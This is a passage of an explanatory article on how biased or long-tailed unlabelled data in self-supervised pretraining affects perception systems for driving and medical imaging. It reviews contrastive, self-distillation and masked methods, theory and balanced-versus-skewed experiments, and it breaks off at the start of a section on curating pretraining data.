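# Biased data in self-supervised pretraining and its effects on safety-critical perception

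## How self-supervised pretraining works and what biased data means

A perception system turns raw sensor data, such as camera images or medical scans, into a description that a machine or a clinician can act on, for example where the pedestrians are or how far a tumour extends. For years, engineers built these systems by training a neural network on examples that people had labelled by hand. Because labels are expensive and unlabelled images are plentiful, many developers now train in two stages. They first train a network on unlabelled data with a task made from the data itself, such as filling in a hidden part of an image. This is called self-supervised learning, or self-supervised pretraining when it serves as a first, general stage of training. They then adapt the network to a particular task with a much smaller labelled set.

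Unlabelled data can be skewed. If it contains few images of wheelchair users or wet roads at night, the network may represent them poorly, or it may rely on cues that hold in the training images but fail on the street. When the network is used in a vehicle, a hospital or a factory, the resulting errors can injure people. It is hard to establish how much pretraining contributes to these errors, because a detector may miss wheelchair users for other reasons, and developers of deployed systems often do not disclose how they pretrained them.

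### One camera frame, from collection to use

Suppose a car's front camera records a woman in a wheelchair crossing an unmarked road at night. The frame joins a pool of millions of others, and nobody labels the woman in it. During pretraining, software feeds such frames to an encoder (or backbone), a network that turns each input into a list of numbers called features or a representation. The software adjusts the encoder until it does well at the self-supervised task. Developers then keep the encoder and discard any parts used only for that task. A large pretrained model reused for many tasks is called a foundation model.

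The engineers then fine-tune the pretrained network. They add a few layers that output boxes and train all the layers, old and new, on labelled images in which annotators have boxed every pedestrian. In use, the detector receives new frames and passes its boxes to the software that plans the car's path. Its miss rate is the share of objects it fails to detect. If a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 9,500, the miss rate is 5%.

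Some systems plan a driving path directly from the encoder's output, without a detector. *Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between universities and the carmaker XPENG, started from the published weights of Meta's video encoder V-JEPA 2. Meta had pretrained that encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The team continued the pretraining on 330 hours of unlabelled front-camera video from three public datasets, cut into eight-frame clips, and then trained the network to reproduce the paths that human drivers had taken. With this simple planner, the system scored 89.0 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades planned paths, against 86.1 for the best earlier system of its kind. The earlier systems used encoders of other sizes and less video, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining. The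 planner depends on data from every stage of this training, and the driving team did not collect the largest set, the internet video.

### Four training tasks

In contrastive learning the network has to recognise that two views come from the same image. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built from few parts. For each of N images in a batch, the software makes two altered copies by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns all 2N views into features, and a small extra network maps each set of features to a shorter list of numbers, z. For two views i and j of one image the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

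ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], with the sum running over every view k except i itself.

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close cases. The loss falls when the two views of the night frame get similar features, and it rises when that frame's features resemble those of anything else in the batch. The formula doesn't take into account what the images depict, so if a batch holds two different frames of wheelchair users, training pushes their features apart too.

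Self-distillation does not require comparison with other images. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method in which two networks of identical design receive different crops of the same image. The student gets large and small crops, the teacher gets only large ones, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. After each step, the teacher's weights become λ times their old value plus (1 − λ) times the student's, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1, so the teacher is a slow-moving average of the student. The networks could match by giving the same answer for every image, a failure known as collapse. DINO prevents this with two corrections to the teacher's output, one that stops any single answer from dominating and one that stops all answers from becoming equally likely.

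Masked modelling is the fill-in-the-blank task. The masked autoencoder (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*) divides an image into 196 patches and removes 75% of them at random, which leaves 49. The encoder processes only those 49. A small second network, the decoder, then reconstructs the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches alone. Removing this many patches matters because a network can fill in a single missing patch by extending the lines and textures around it. Developers discard the decoder after pretraining.

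The fourth task is to predict what comes next in a video, either as pixels or as features, which takes less computation. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) trains a driving model to predict the features of the following frame from past frames and the car's change of position and heading. The target features come from DINOv3, Meta's 2025 successor to DINO, which stays fixed during training. If those features contain little information about a dimly lit person at the roadside, the model receives little penalty for failing to predict that person. This task overlaps with masked modelling. V-JEPA 2 hides blocks of a video in space and time and predicts their features, and *ReDrive* (2026) continues that masked task on driving video before training on future features.

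Contrastive training on images and captions looks similar to self-supervised training on images alone, and the two are often grouped together. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), takes a batch of N images with their N captions and learns to pick the true pairs out of the N × N possible ones. Its training signal therefore comes from words that people wrote. Radford and colleagues note that earlier papers had described methods of this sort as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Usage is still unsettled. The review *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) discusses CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays and their clinical reports, alongside encoders trained without text. Captions add a bias of their own because people mention some things in a picture and leave others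 out, so a flaw in CLIP is weak evidence about an encoder trained without captions.

The term "self-supervised learning" also needs care in older driving papers. When Chiaroni, Rahal and colleagues surveyed the field in *Self-supervised learning for autonomous vehicles perception* (2019), the term mostly meant that one sensor or algorithm automatically produced labels for another to learn from, as in the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge.

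### Testing and reusing an encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, which makes it hard to tell what pretraining contributed. Researchers therefore also test encoders frozen, training only the layers added on top. If the only added layer is a linear classifier, the test is called a linear probe, and its accuracy measures how well a linear combination of the features can predict the labels.

Linear probing and fine-tuning can give different results. Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained the same encoder with a shallow decoder and with a deeper one. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, linear probes reached 65.5% accuracy with the shallow decoder and 73.5% with the deeper one, but after fine-tuning the figures were 84.8% and 84.9%. Caron and colleagues add that the results of both tests vary widely with settings such as the learning rate. A poor linear probe result for some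 group is therefore a reason to investigate further, and a separate experiment is needed to find out whether the weakness remains after fine-tuning.

Pretrained encoders are currently reused both frozen and fine-tuned. *The Constant Eye* (2026) describes a driving planner that keeps DINOv3 strictly frozen and trains only a small adapter and the planning layers. For medical images, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a small annotated set and keeping the encoder fixed as the two standard approaches. *USF-MAE* (2025) applies masked autoencoding to ultrasound images, most of which are stored in hospital archives without usable labels. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) documents a brain-scan competition in which 18 teams pretrained encoders and fine-tuned them to classify infarcts, outline meningiomas (a type of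 brain tumour) and estimate brain age. The organisers report that the best models, pretrained on data from outside the test domain, beat specialist models trained on data from within it.

These research systems show that self-supervised encoders are a realistic option in safety-critical work, but they don't show what any given product contains. Pretraining varies even among published camera systems for 3D driving perception, for which *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists backbones pretrained with labels, self-supervision, masking or captions.

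### Three kinds of bias in one example

The woman crossing at night can illustrate three separate defects in a pretraining set.

Wheelchair users are under-represented if they are rarer in the data than safe use requires. A dataset can therefore match their frequency on the street and still under-represent them. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, all engineers at Bosch, note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that there are usually fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians and that data will reflect this. They also point out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one. Driving data is typically long-tailed, with a few very common kinds of example and many rare ones. The imbalance ratio measures this by dividing the count of the most common class by that of the rarest, so 9,900 people on foot and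 100 in wheelchairs give a ratio of 99.

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not reliably in deployment. If nearly every pedestrian in the training data, wheelchair user or not, is on a striped crossing, the learned features may register the stripes more strongly than the person. That cue is missing on an unmarked road. Adding more images of wheelchair users on striped crossings would increase their count but would not fix this problem.

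The pool might also contain many wheelchair users by day and none after dark. This is a coverage gap, meaning that a condition the system will meet is absent, or nearly absent, from the data. A night frame of a wheelchair user is then an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in training. An absence counts as a gap only if it falls within the operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather, light, speeds and road users, in which a system is meant to work. If a car's maker restricts it to daylight, the missing night frames are not a gap.

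Other faults can also cause a detector to miss the same pedestrian. A camera may record too little light for any detector to find her, and more training data cannot fix that. *Forging Spatial Intelligence* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of pretraining for autonomous systems, describes each sensor's weaknesses: cameras perform poorly in low light and bad weather, laser scanners (LiDAR) return only sparse points, and radar works in bad weather but has low resolution. An annotator may have labelled the wheelchair as a bicycle, an error that can enter fine-tuning and testing but not label-free pretraining. Or an attacker may have added altered images to the training data so that the network learns a chosen mistake. This is called data poisoning, and unlike ordinary bias, the harm is intentional.

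### Why missing labels hide the skew

Rare classes are harder to identify in unlabelled data because there are no annotations to count. In a labelled dataset, anyone can count the boxes marked "wheelchair user" and see that there are few. The training loss is little help, because it is averaged over all the training data and barely changes if the encoder handles one frame in ten thousand badly.

Driving footage often comes with metadata on place, time and weather, which can reveal some of the bias in a dataset. Of the 22 driving datasets in the survey by Wang, Kong and colleagues, seven contain only daytime scenes, and all those with a stated region come from Asia, Europe or North America. This metadata doesn't show who is in the frames, and that gap also affects testing. If the 9,900 people on foot and 100 in wheelchairs were used as a test set, and a detector missed 5% of the first group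 and 60% of the second, its overall miss rate would be 5.55%. The separate rates could not be calculated unless someone had labelled the wheelchair users.

Developers can group images by similarity instead of by label. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) sorted about 17 billion Instagram images into a five-level hierarchy of clusters, with 200 million at the bottom and 25,000 at the top, and then sampled evenly across it. They write that the resulting 1,689 million images guarantee balanced coverage of the visual concepts on the web. That is a strong claim, because the clusters depend on features from an earlier encoder, DINOv2. If DINOv2 gives people in wheelchairs much the same features as people on foot, images of both will fall into the same clusters, and sampling evenly across clusters will not make wheelchair users more common in the dataset.

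### Where bias enters

Bias can first enter when the data is collected. DINOv3 started with public Instagram posts, and Drive-JEPA used only front-facing cameras. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs using 500,000 search queries, based on every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Things that people mostly describe in other languages were therefore less likely to be included.

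Filtering changes the mix again. Besides the clustered images, Siméoni and colleagues retrieved images similar to chosen seed datasets, so the choice of seeds determined what counted as relevant. They also added whole public collections, including one of street-level photographs. They drew a tenth of all training batches from ImageNet alone, although its 1.28 million images make up far less than a tenth of the pool. A developer who knows only the dataset's size cannot tell which images influenced the encoder most.

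The training task can introduce a wrong cue even when the data is sound. Chen and colleagues found that if SimCLR's two views differ only by cropping, the network can match them almost perfectly and still learn poor features. They attribute this to crops of one photograph sharing a colour distribution, which lets the network identify the pair by colour alone. Increasing the colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength raised linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Masked autoencoding has a different weakness. A distant pedestrian fills few pixels, so reconstructing the pedestrian badly adds little to the loss.

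Fine-tuning adds a second dataset with its own skew and a fixed list of classes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, whose riders are missing from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally classify these riders as pedestrians. Standard losses also weight every example equally, whatever the consequences of an error.

A high miss rate for wheelchair users at night could come from a fault at any of these stages. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) gives a reason to suspect the encoder, because its robot-control model works with the encoder's features and its abilities depend on what those features capture. But an experimenter can show that the pretraining data is responsible only by changing that data and keeping everything after it the same.

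## Theory and controlled experiments on skewed pretraining data

Because the training loss is an average, rare images have little influence on it. Suppose that 1,000 of a million driving frames show a wheelchair user and that the loss is 1 on every frame. If the loss on those 1,000 frames doubles, the average rises to only 1.001. Reducing the loss on the other frames by about 0.1% would cancel the rise.

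Despite this arithmetic, the encoder may represent wheelchair users well, because what it learns about wheels, seated people or street lighting from common frames may also be useful for the rare ones. The damage depends on how well these features transfer, and on whether the training task worsens the representation of rare images in some way beyond giving them little weight. Researchers have studied both questions with simplified mathematical models and by pretraining encoders on different mixes of data.

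### What a rare image contributes to a contrastive batch

In contrastive learning each image also serves as a comparison for the others, so its effect depends on what else is in the batch. As Bai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Out-of-Distribution Data in Self-Supervised Long-Tail Learning*, point out, a batch of B images gives each view 2(B − 1) comparisons. Let z be the features of one view, scaled to length 1, z⁺ those of the other copy of the same image, and zₖ those of a view of another image. If pₖ is view k's share of the denominator in the SimCLR loss given earlier, the gradient of that loss, L, with respect to z is

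∂L/∂z = (1/τ) Σₖ pₖ (zₖ − z⁺).

A training step therefore moves z towards its own copy and away from the other views, most strongly away from those most similar to it.

SimCLR's default batch holds 4,096 images, and training compares each view of an image with 8,190 views of other images. If 0.1% of frames show a wheelchair user, a batch contains about four of them, so each view of a wheelchair user is compared with only about eight views of other wheelchair users. If batches hold 256 images, 77% of them contain no wheelchair user. Training therefore rarely requires the encoder to distinguish one wheelchair user from another. The encoder can often tell the rare frame from the rest of the batch by any distinctive detail, which need not be the wheelchair. Every batch contains many similar images of walking pedestrians, so the encoder has to register finer differences between them.

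Bai and colleagues describe the resulting feature space as dominated by common classes, with rare images left as outliers in sparse regions. They use this to find rare images without labels. For each image, they add up the largest 2% of the shares pₖ, and a small sum means the image has few close neighbours. In tests on long-tailed data with known labels, this score was effective at picking out images from rare classes. Sparse surroundings are therefore a usable sign of rarity, though an image can also be an outlier for other reasons, such as a dirty lens.

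Masked autoencoders compute the loss on each image without comparing it to the other images in the batch, so rare images are affected only by their small weight in the average loss.

### A preference for clusters of equal size

Some methods also favour features that sort the data into groups of similar size, because of the part of the loss that prevents collapse. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proved that several of these losses are variants of k-means, a procedure that divides data into k groups so that each point lies close to the average of its group. K-means works best when the groups are about equally large. The proofs cover VICReg, SwAV and Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), and extend to SimCLR under further assumptions.

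MSN makes the preference easy to see. Its encoder gives each image a list of probabilities p over K clusters, and training minimises

(1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ⁺, pₙ) − λ H(p̄).

The first term is small when two views of an image receive the same assignment. In the second term, p̄ is the average assignment over all N images and H(p̄) is its entropy, which is largest when the images are spread evenly over the clusters. The earlier example had 9,900 people on foot and 100 in wheelchairs. With only two clusters, the entropy is 0.056 if the encoder separates the wheelchair users, and 0.693 if it separates people in light clothes from an equal number in dark clothes. The loss therefore favours the split by clothing. A real system has far more than two clusters, so it can make smaller distinctions, but the loss still favours clusters of equal size.

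Assran and colleagues tested whether this pressure can remove a visible feature. They took greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small pictures, and pasted a handwritten digit into the top left corner of each. The digits followed a power law with exponent 0.5, which makes the most common digit only about three times as frequent as the rarest. When the loss favoured clusters of equal size, the encoder discarded the digit, and an image's nearest neighbours in feature space had other digits. When the team changed only the loss, so that it favoured clusters whose sizes matched the digits' true frequencies, the neighbours had the same digit. The example is artificial, but its skew is mild by the standards of road data.

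Their larger experiment used the ordinary ImageNet dataset and changed only which images appeared together in a batch. Balanced batches each drew on 960 of the 1,000 classes, while skewed batches drew on eight classes for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. Every image kept the same overall chance of selection. With skewed batches, ImageNet accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. The masked autoencoder and data2vec, which predicts features, do not compute statistics over a batch, and they lost only 0.1 and 0.8 points respectively.

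The loss was also selective. On KITTI, a driving dataset, the three affected methods' depth-estimation scores changed by between −1.6 and +1.2 points. Their encoders had kept information about geometry but lost information about what kinds of objects were in the images. This would be a problem for a vehicle, because good distance estimates would not reveal the weakness in recognizing objects.

Batches with two classes are much more extreme than random batches from a long-tailed dataset, so the 17.7 points do not measure the harm when a dataset is missing a few wheelchair users. The experiment is more relevant to how engineers load driving video. If software fills each batch with neighbouring frames from a few recordings, the batch may contain only one road, hour and kind of weather, even when the whole dataset is varied.

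Assran and colleagues also pretrained on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally skewed collection of about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species. Changing the loss to favour cluster sizes that match the true class frequencies, instead of equal clusters, raised the score on all six tasks they tried, including from 29.1% to 32.1% on species recognition and from 68.2% to 70.9% on KITTI. The reverse mismatch did more damage, as a loss that favoured long-tailed cluster sizes on the nearly balanced ImageNet cut later accuracy on species recognition from 41.9% to 22.0%. These results support the explanation, but a developer with unlabelled data does not know the true frequencies. A generic power law raised species recognition on iNaturalist by only one point.

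### Balanced and skewed datasets of the same size

A long-tailed dataset often has fewer images than the balanced set researchers cut it from, and a smaller dataset by itself harms an encoder. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of skew from the effect of size by comparing balanced and skewed sets with equal numbers of images. They also asked whether skew harms pretraining with labels more than pretraining without them.

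For ImageNet, they built a long-tailed set of 115,846 images, whose rarest class had five images, and a more extreme set of 80,218, whose rarest class had three. They report imbalance as the number of images in the rarest class divided by the number in the most common class. The values are 0.004 and 0.0025, which correspond to imbalance ratios of 250 and 400. For CIFAR-10, they built sets of 20,431 and 12,406 images, with ratios of 10 and 100. They also made smaller versions of each set, down to an eighth of its size. They pretrained ResNet encoders, a standard type of image network, some with labels and others with self-supervision. The self-supervised methods were MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and SimSiam, which matches two views of an image without comparing them with other images.

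To test what the encoders had learned about ImageNet, Liu and colleagues froze them and trained a linear probe on the full, balanced dataset, so the probe had plenty of labelled examples of every class. The results at the ratio of 250 are below, where relative loss is the fall in accuracy divided by the balanced accuracy.

| Pretraining images | MoCo v2, balanced → skewed | Relative loss | Supervised, balanced → skewed | Relative loss |
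|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4% → 49.5% | 1.8% | 54.3% → 52.9% | 2.6% |
| 87,000 | 43.5% → 43.2% | 0.7% | 51.6% → 49.6% | 3.9% |
| 58,000 | 40.9% → 39.5% | 3.4% | 46.1% → 44.0% | 4.6% |
| 29,000 | 37.0% → 36.6% | 1.1% | 40.5% → 37.3% | 7.9% |
| 14,000 | 30.8% → 30.5% | 1.0% | 26.3% → 24.9% | 5.3% |

Self-supervised pretraining lost less accuracy at every size. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern at the ratio of 400, although they list no accuracies for balanced runs at matching sizes. They give no error bars for the ImageNet probes, so a difference of 0.3 points may be due to chance.

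MoCo v2 was more robust to skew, but it was more accurate than the supervised encoder only at the smallest dataset size. With 116,000 skewed images, the supervised encoder reached 52.9% and MoCo v2 reached 49.5%. The quantity of data also mattered much more than the skew. Halving the balanced set from 116,000 to 58,000 images lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by 9.5 points, while skewing the full-size set lowered it by 0.9.

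The gap nearly vanished when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on new tasks. Averaged over four datasets of birds, cars, pets and aircraft, pretraining on the largest skewed set instead of its balanced counterpart lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 80.2% for MoCo v2, from 80.7% to 80.6% for SimSiam, and from 76.6% to 75.5% for the supervised encoder. Results were similar for object detection, which is closer to what a car's perception system does. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, the detection score fell from 78.3 to 77.9 with MoCo v2 and from 74.8 to 74.0 with supervised pretraining.

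In the same work, Liu and colleagues did find that the encoder overfitted rare images more than common ones during pretraining. They trained SimSiam on a version of CIFAR-10 with five common and five rare classes, and compared its loss on training images with its loss on new ones. The gap was 0.035 for common classes and 0.081 for rare ones. With balanced data, the two gaps were almost equal, at 0.038 and 0.037. In this setting, the skew lowered average accuracy from 85.8% to 84.3%. They used the finding to design a method that regularises rare images more strongly.

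### Why common classes can help rare ones

To explain the smaller loss under self-supervision, Liu and colleagues built a model with three classes in which they could prove what each kind of training learns. Each input is a list of d numbers. Two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂, carry all the useful information, and the rest is noise. The classes are

- class 1 (common): x = e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- class 2 (common): x = −e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
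- class 3 (rare): x = e₂ + ρξ

Here q is 0 or 1 with equal chance, ξ is random noise in every dimension, and τ and ρ set the size of the variation along e₂ and of the noise. (This τ is unrelated to the one in the contrastive loss.)

For example, classes 1 and 2 could be people walking right and left, where e₁ is the direction of travel and e₂ measures how low a person's head is. Walkers come in two heights, which are equally common in both directions. Class 3 would be wheelchair users, whose heads are lower than any walker's. Head height therefore identifies the rare class but doesn't help tell the two common classes apart.

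The theorem sets τ = d^(1/5) and ρ = d^(−1/5), and assumes plenty of common examples but at most d^(1/5) rare ones. With d = 100,000, about the number of values in a small colour photograph, τ is 10, ρ is 0.1, and there are at most ten rare examples.

In the model, supervised training finds the smallest weights that separate the labelled examples by a fixed margin. Telling walkers apart requires only e₁. Weights on e₂ could separate the rare class, but memorising the noise in its ten examples requires smaller weights. This is because the noise, though only 0.1 in each dimension, has a total length of about 32 over 100,000 dimensions, while the useful signal along e₂ has length 1. The memorised noise separates those ten examples correctly but doesn't help classify the next wheelchair user.

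The self-supervised network trains without labels. Its loss rewards agreement between two noisy copies of the same input, and in this linear model it keeps the directions in which the data varies most. The mean squared value along e₂ is about 50, because half the walkers lie ten units from the origin in that direction. It is about 1 along e₁ and about 0.01 in any other direction. So the network learns e₂ from the walkers, and a classifier later trained to recognise wheelchair users can use that feature.

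Let w₁ to wₘ be the rows of the weight matrix that produces the features. With high probability, supervised training gives Σᵢ⟨e₂, wᵢ⟩² ≤ O(d^(−1/10)), so its features contain almost nothing of e₂ when d is large. For self-supervised training, the part of e₂ that the features preserve has length at least 1 − O(d^(−1/5)). The supervised bound shrinks slowly. At d = 100,000, d^(−1/10) is still 0.32, and the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. The result describes a tendency as d grows and gives no error rate for a real encoder.

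The argument also depends on the common classes varying along the direction that identifies the rare one. If all walkers had the same height, e₂ would appear only in the ten rare examples and the argument would fail. On a road, an encoder might learn about wheels from bicycles and prams, which are common. But it could not learn how headlights reflect off a wheelchair's frame in this way if hardly any images of common objects contain a similar reflection.

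Liu and colleagues tested the idea on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, with 5,000 images in each of five common classes and ten in each of five rare ones. Images from the common classes showed the labelled object in the left half and had a right half taken from a random photograph, while images from the rare classes were blank on the left and showed the object on the right. They trained encoders on this data with SimCLR and with supervised learning, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features using 25,000 labelled images of the rare classes. The classifier's accuracy was 70.1% with the SimCLR features and 44.3% with the supervised ones. With an encoder trained with labels on only the 50 rare images, accuracy was 36.5%, about the same as with a randomly initialized encoder.

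The difference is large, but the set-up favors self-supervision. If the random right halves come from all ten classes, as the description suggests, about half of the 25,000 common images contain part of an object from a "rare" class, so those objects are rare only in the labels. The test shows that SimCLR learns from content that the labels don't describe, but not that it can represent objects that almost never appear in the pretraining images.

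### SimCLR results by class frequency

A more recent comparison looks less reassuring. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (Hoang, Lee and Kang, 2025) reports SimCLR's accuracy after pretraining on balanced and long-tailed subsets of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The subsets have the same total size, and the long-tailed ones have an imbalance ratio of 100. The researchers divide the classes into three groups by how many images each class has in the long-tailed subset.

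| Dataset | Pretraining data | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Balanced | 85.43% | 85.96% | 82.33% | 84.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed | 82.40% | 73.91% | 70.19% | 75.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Balanced | 48.97% | 48.69% | 47.56% | 48.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Long-tailed | 51.50% | 45.58% | 45.96% | 47.65% |

On CIFAR-10, rare classes lost 12.1 points of accuracy and common ones lost 3.0. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but this average understates the harm from the skew because a gain of 2.5 points for common classes partly offset losses of 3.1 for medium classes and 1.6 for rare ones.

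In part, the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues asked whether self-supervised encoders lose less than supervised ones. Hoang and colleagues did not include a supervised encoder in this comparison, so their results cannot contradict that claim. A self-supervised encoder could lose 12 points on rare classes and still be the better choice if a supervised one lost 20.

Findings on the size of the loss nevertheless conflict. On CIFAR-10 at the same ratio of 100, Liu and colleagues found that SimSiam fell from 82.0% to 81.4%. That is a loss of 0.6 points, compared with 9.3 for SimCLR. Averaging across classes cannot easily explain the difference. If three of the ten classes had lost 12 points while the overall average fell by 0.6, the other seven would have had to gain more than four points on average.

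The choice of method may partly explain the difference in results. SimCLR, a contrastive method, compares images within a batch and, under certain assumptions, is biased toward clusters of equal size. SimSiam does not compare different images with each other. But MoCo v2 is also contrastive, and its performance losses on ImageNet were small.

The labels used to train the final classifier are another possible cause. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on the full balanced dataset. Hoang and colleagues describe their linear probe once as "training/evaluating on a long-tailed dataset" and elsewhere as using "the entire data with labels". If the probe was trained on skewed labels, it would itself favour common classes, and some of the 12 points would come from the probe rather than from pretraining.

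The comparison also has no error bars, and its long-tailed figures match, to two decimal places, those that Bai and colleagues published for SimCLR two years earlier. This suggests that Hoang and colleagues reused them. If so, the balanced and skewed encoders may have come from separate projects with small differences in training. The table is good evidence that skew is associated with poor results on rare classes under SimCLR, but weak evidence of how far the pretraining data lowered those results.

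In *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues also found a bias towards common classes, especially when the later task supplied only a few labelled examples. Rare road users are usually scarce in the labelled data as well.

### Removing people and changing the mix of voices

Removing something from a dataset completely is a harsher test than skewing its class counts. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a pretraining set of Flickr photographs without people, mainly to protect privacy. They began with a public collection of 100 million images, kept those with a permissive licence, and used face and person detectors to discard images of people. After they limited each photographer to 80 pictures, paid annotators checked the remainder by hand. The final set is about the size of ImageNet.

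The researchers pretrained encoders with MoCo v2 and fine-tuned them on COCO, a labelled set of everyday scenes that includes people. They measured detection by average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed objects and false alarms. For people, the score was 55.5 after pretraining on either PASS or ImageNet. On dense pose estimation, which maps each visible point of a person to a point on a model of the body, the score was 64.9 with PASS and 65.0 with ImageNet. Pretraining did matter. Across all object classes, a detector scored 26.4 when trained from random weights and 38.0 after pretraining on PASS, and the pose network did not train at all from random weights. So the networks evidently learned what they needed from pretraining on pictures without people.

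PASS differs from ImageNet in more than the absence of people, so Asano and colleagues also built a version of PASS without the filter for people, who appeared in 57% of its images. Pretraining on this version raised person detection by only 0.1, to 55.6. The difference was larger when the encoder stayed frozen and each class had just four labelled examples. On Pascal VOC, the average score over all classes was then 59.8 with people in the pretraining data and 57.6 without them. The two pretraining sets shared only about a quarter of their images, so the presence of people may not explain all of that difference.

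PASS is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a coverage gap in pretraining must cause failures later. But it involves a class with abundant labels during fine-tuning. Wheelchair users at night may be missing from the pretraining data and nearly missing from the labelled data. The COCO scores are also not broken down by group of people. Asano and colleagues warn that PASS alone cannot teach a model about people and that the geography of Flickr's users still skews the dataset.

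In *Don't Speak Too Fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) directly varied the shares of female and male voices in speech pretraining data. They pretrained two small models, TERA and APC, on 100 hours of audiobook recordings. TERA reconstructs altered stretches of sound, and APC predicts upcoming sound from what came before. The team used seven mixes of voices, from all female through equal shares to all male, and drew three random datasets for each. They then trained linear models on the pretrained models' features for five tasks, including recognising phonemes, speakers and emotions.

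In most cases, the models pretrained on only one gender did worst. Adding 10–20% of the other gender generally brought performance close to that of balanced data, and sometimes above it. When Meng and colleagues split the test recordings by gender, the effect depended on the task. In speaker identification, accuracy on female voices dropped quickly as the share of male pretraining data rose, and accuracy on male voices dropped as the female share rose. APC showed a similar pattern for phonemes, while emotion recognition was less affected. A small share of data from a group can therefore be enough for some tasks, but 10% is still a hundred times the 0.1% in the wheelchair example.

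Changing the sound itself had a stronger effect. When the researchers doubled the playback speed of the pretraining audio without altering its pitch, TERA's accuracy in identifying speakers fell from 46.2% to 32.4%, and its phoneme error rate rose from 49.6% to 65.4%. Pretraining on the recordings with the most unusual wording changed these figures only to 42.5% and 51.8%. The sped-up dataset contained no speech at normal speed, a complete gap in coverage. Darkness or heavy rain also changes the whole input to a camera, but audio experiments can't establish the size of that effect.

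### From object classes to road conditions

Average accuracy can hide a failing group, as the overall miss rate did in the earlier wheelchair example. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if accuracy on one class falls from 100% to zero, the average on a balanced test set drops by 0.1 points. The 0.9 points that MoCo v2 lost on the largest skewed set could reflect a slight decline across all classes or the total failure of nine, which are very different results for safety. Hoang and colleagues' grouping by frequency is more informative, but each group still combines several classes, and one may be much worse than the rest.

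The difference in scale makes it harder to apply these findings to current encoders. DINOv3's pretraining set of 1,689 million images is more than 14,000 times as large as the biggest long-tailed ImageNet set in Liu and colleagues' experiments. At that size, a class that makes up 0.1% of the data has about 1.7 million images, so it is not rare in the theorem's sense of having too few examples to learn from. The class still has a small weight in the average loss, however, because that weight depends on its proportion of the data. Neither the imbalance ratio nor the image count alone therefore indicates how well a large encoder will represent a class.

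A class label is also a poor substitute for a road condition. ImageNet and CIFAR photographs usually show one main object, and the researchers made a class rare by removing whole pictures of it. In a driving frame, a wheelchair user may take up a few hundred pixels among cars, buildings and other pedestrians. A dataset may also have many frames of each condition but almost none of a combination. If 0.1% of a million frames show a wheelchair user, 10% were taken at night and 5% show rain, and the three are independent, only five frames show a wheelchair user on a rainy night. The encoder might combine what it has learned about wheelchairs by day with what it has learned about other pedestrians in the dark and rain. Liu and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to hope so, but their experiments varied the number of images per class and did not test such combinations.

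## Experiments that curate, reweight or add to the pretraining data

A developer who suspects that a pretraining set is skewed can choose its images more carefully, weight rare images more heavily in the loss, or add images. Experiments with these remedies also help to establish why the learned features are weak. If changing only the data improves the features, the old data was at least partly responsible.

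### Selecting images that resemble a seed set

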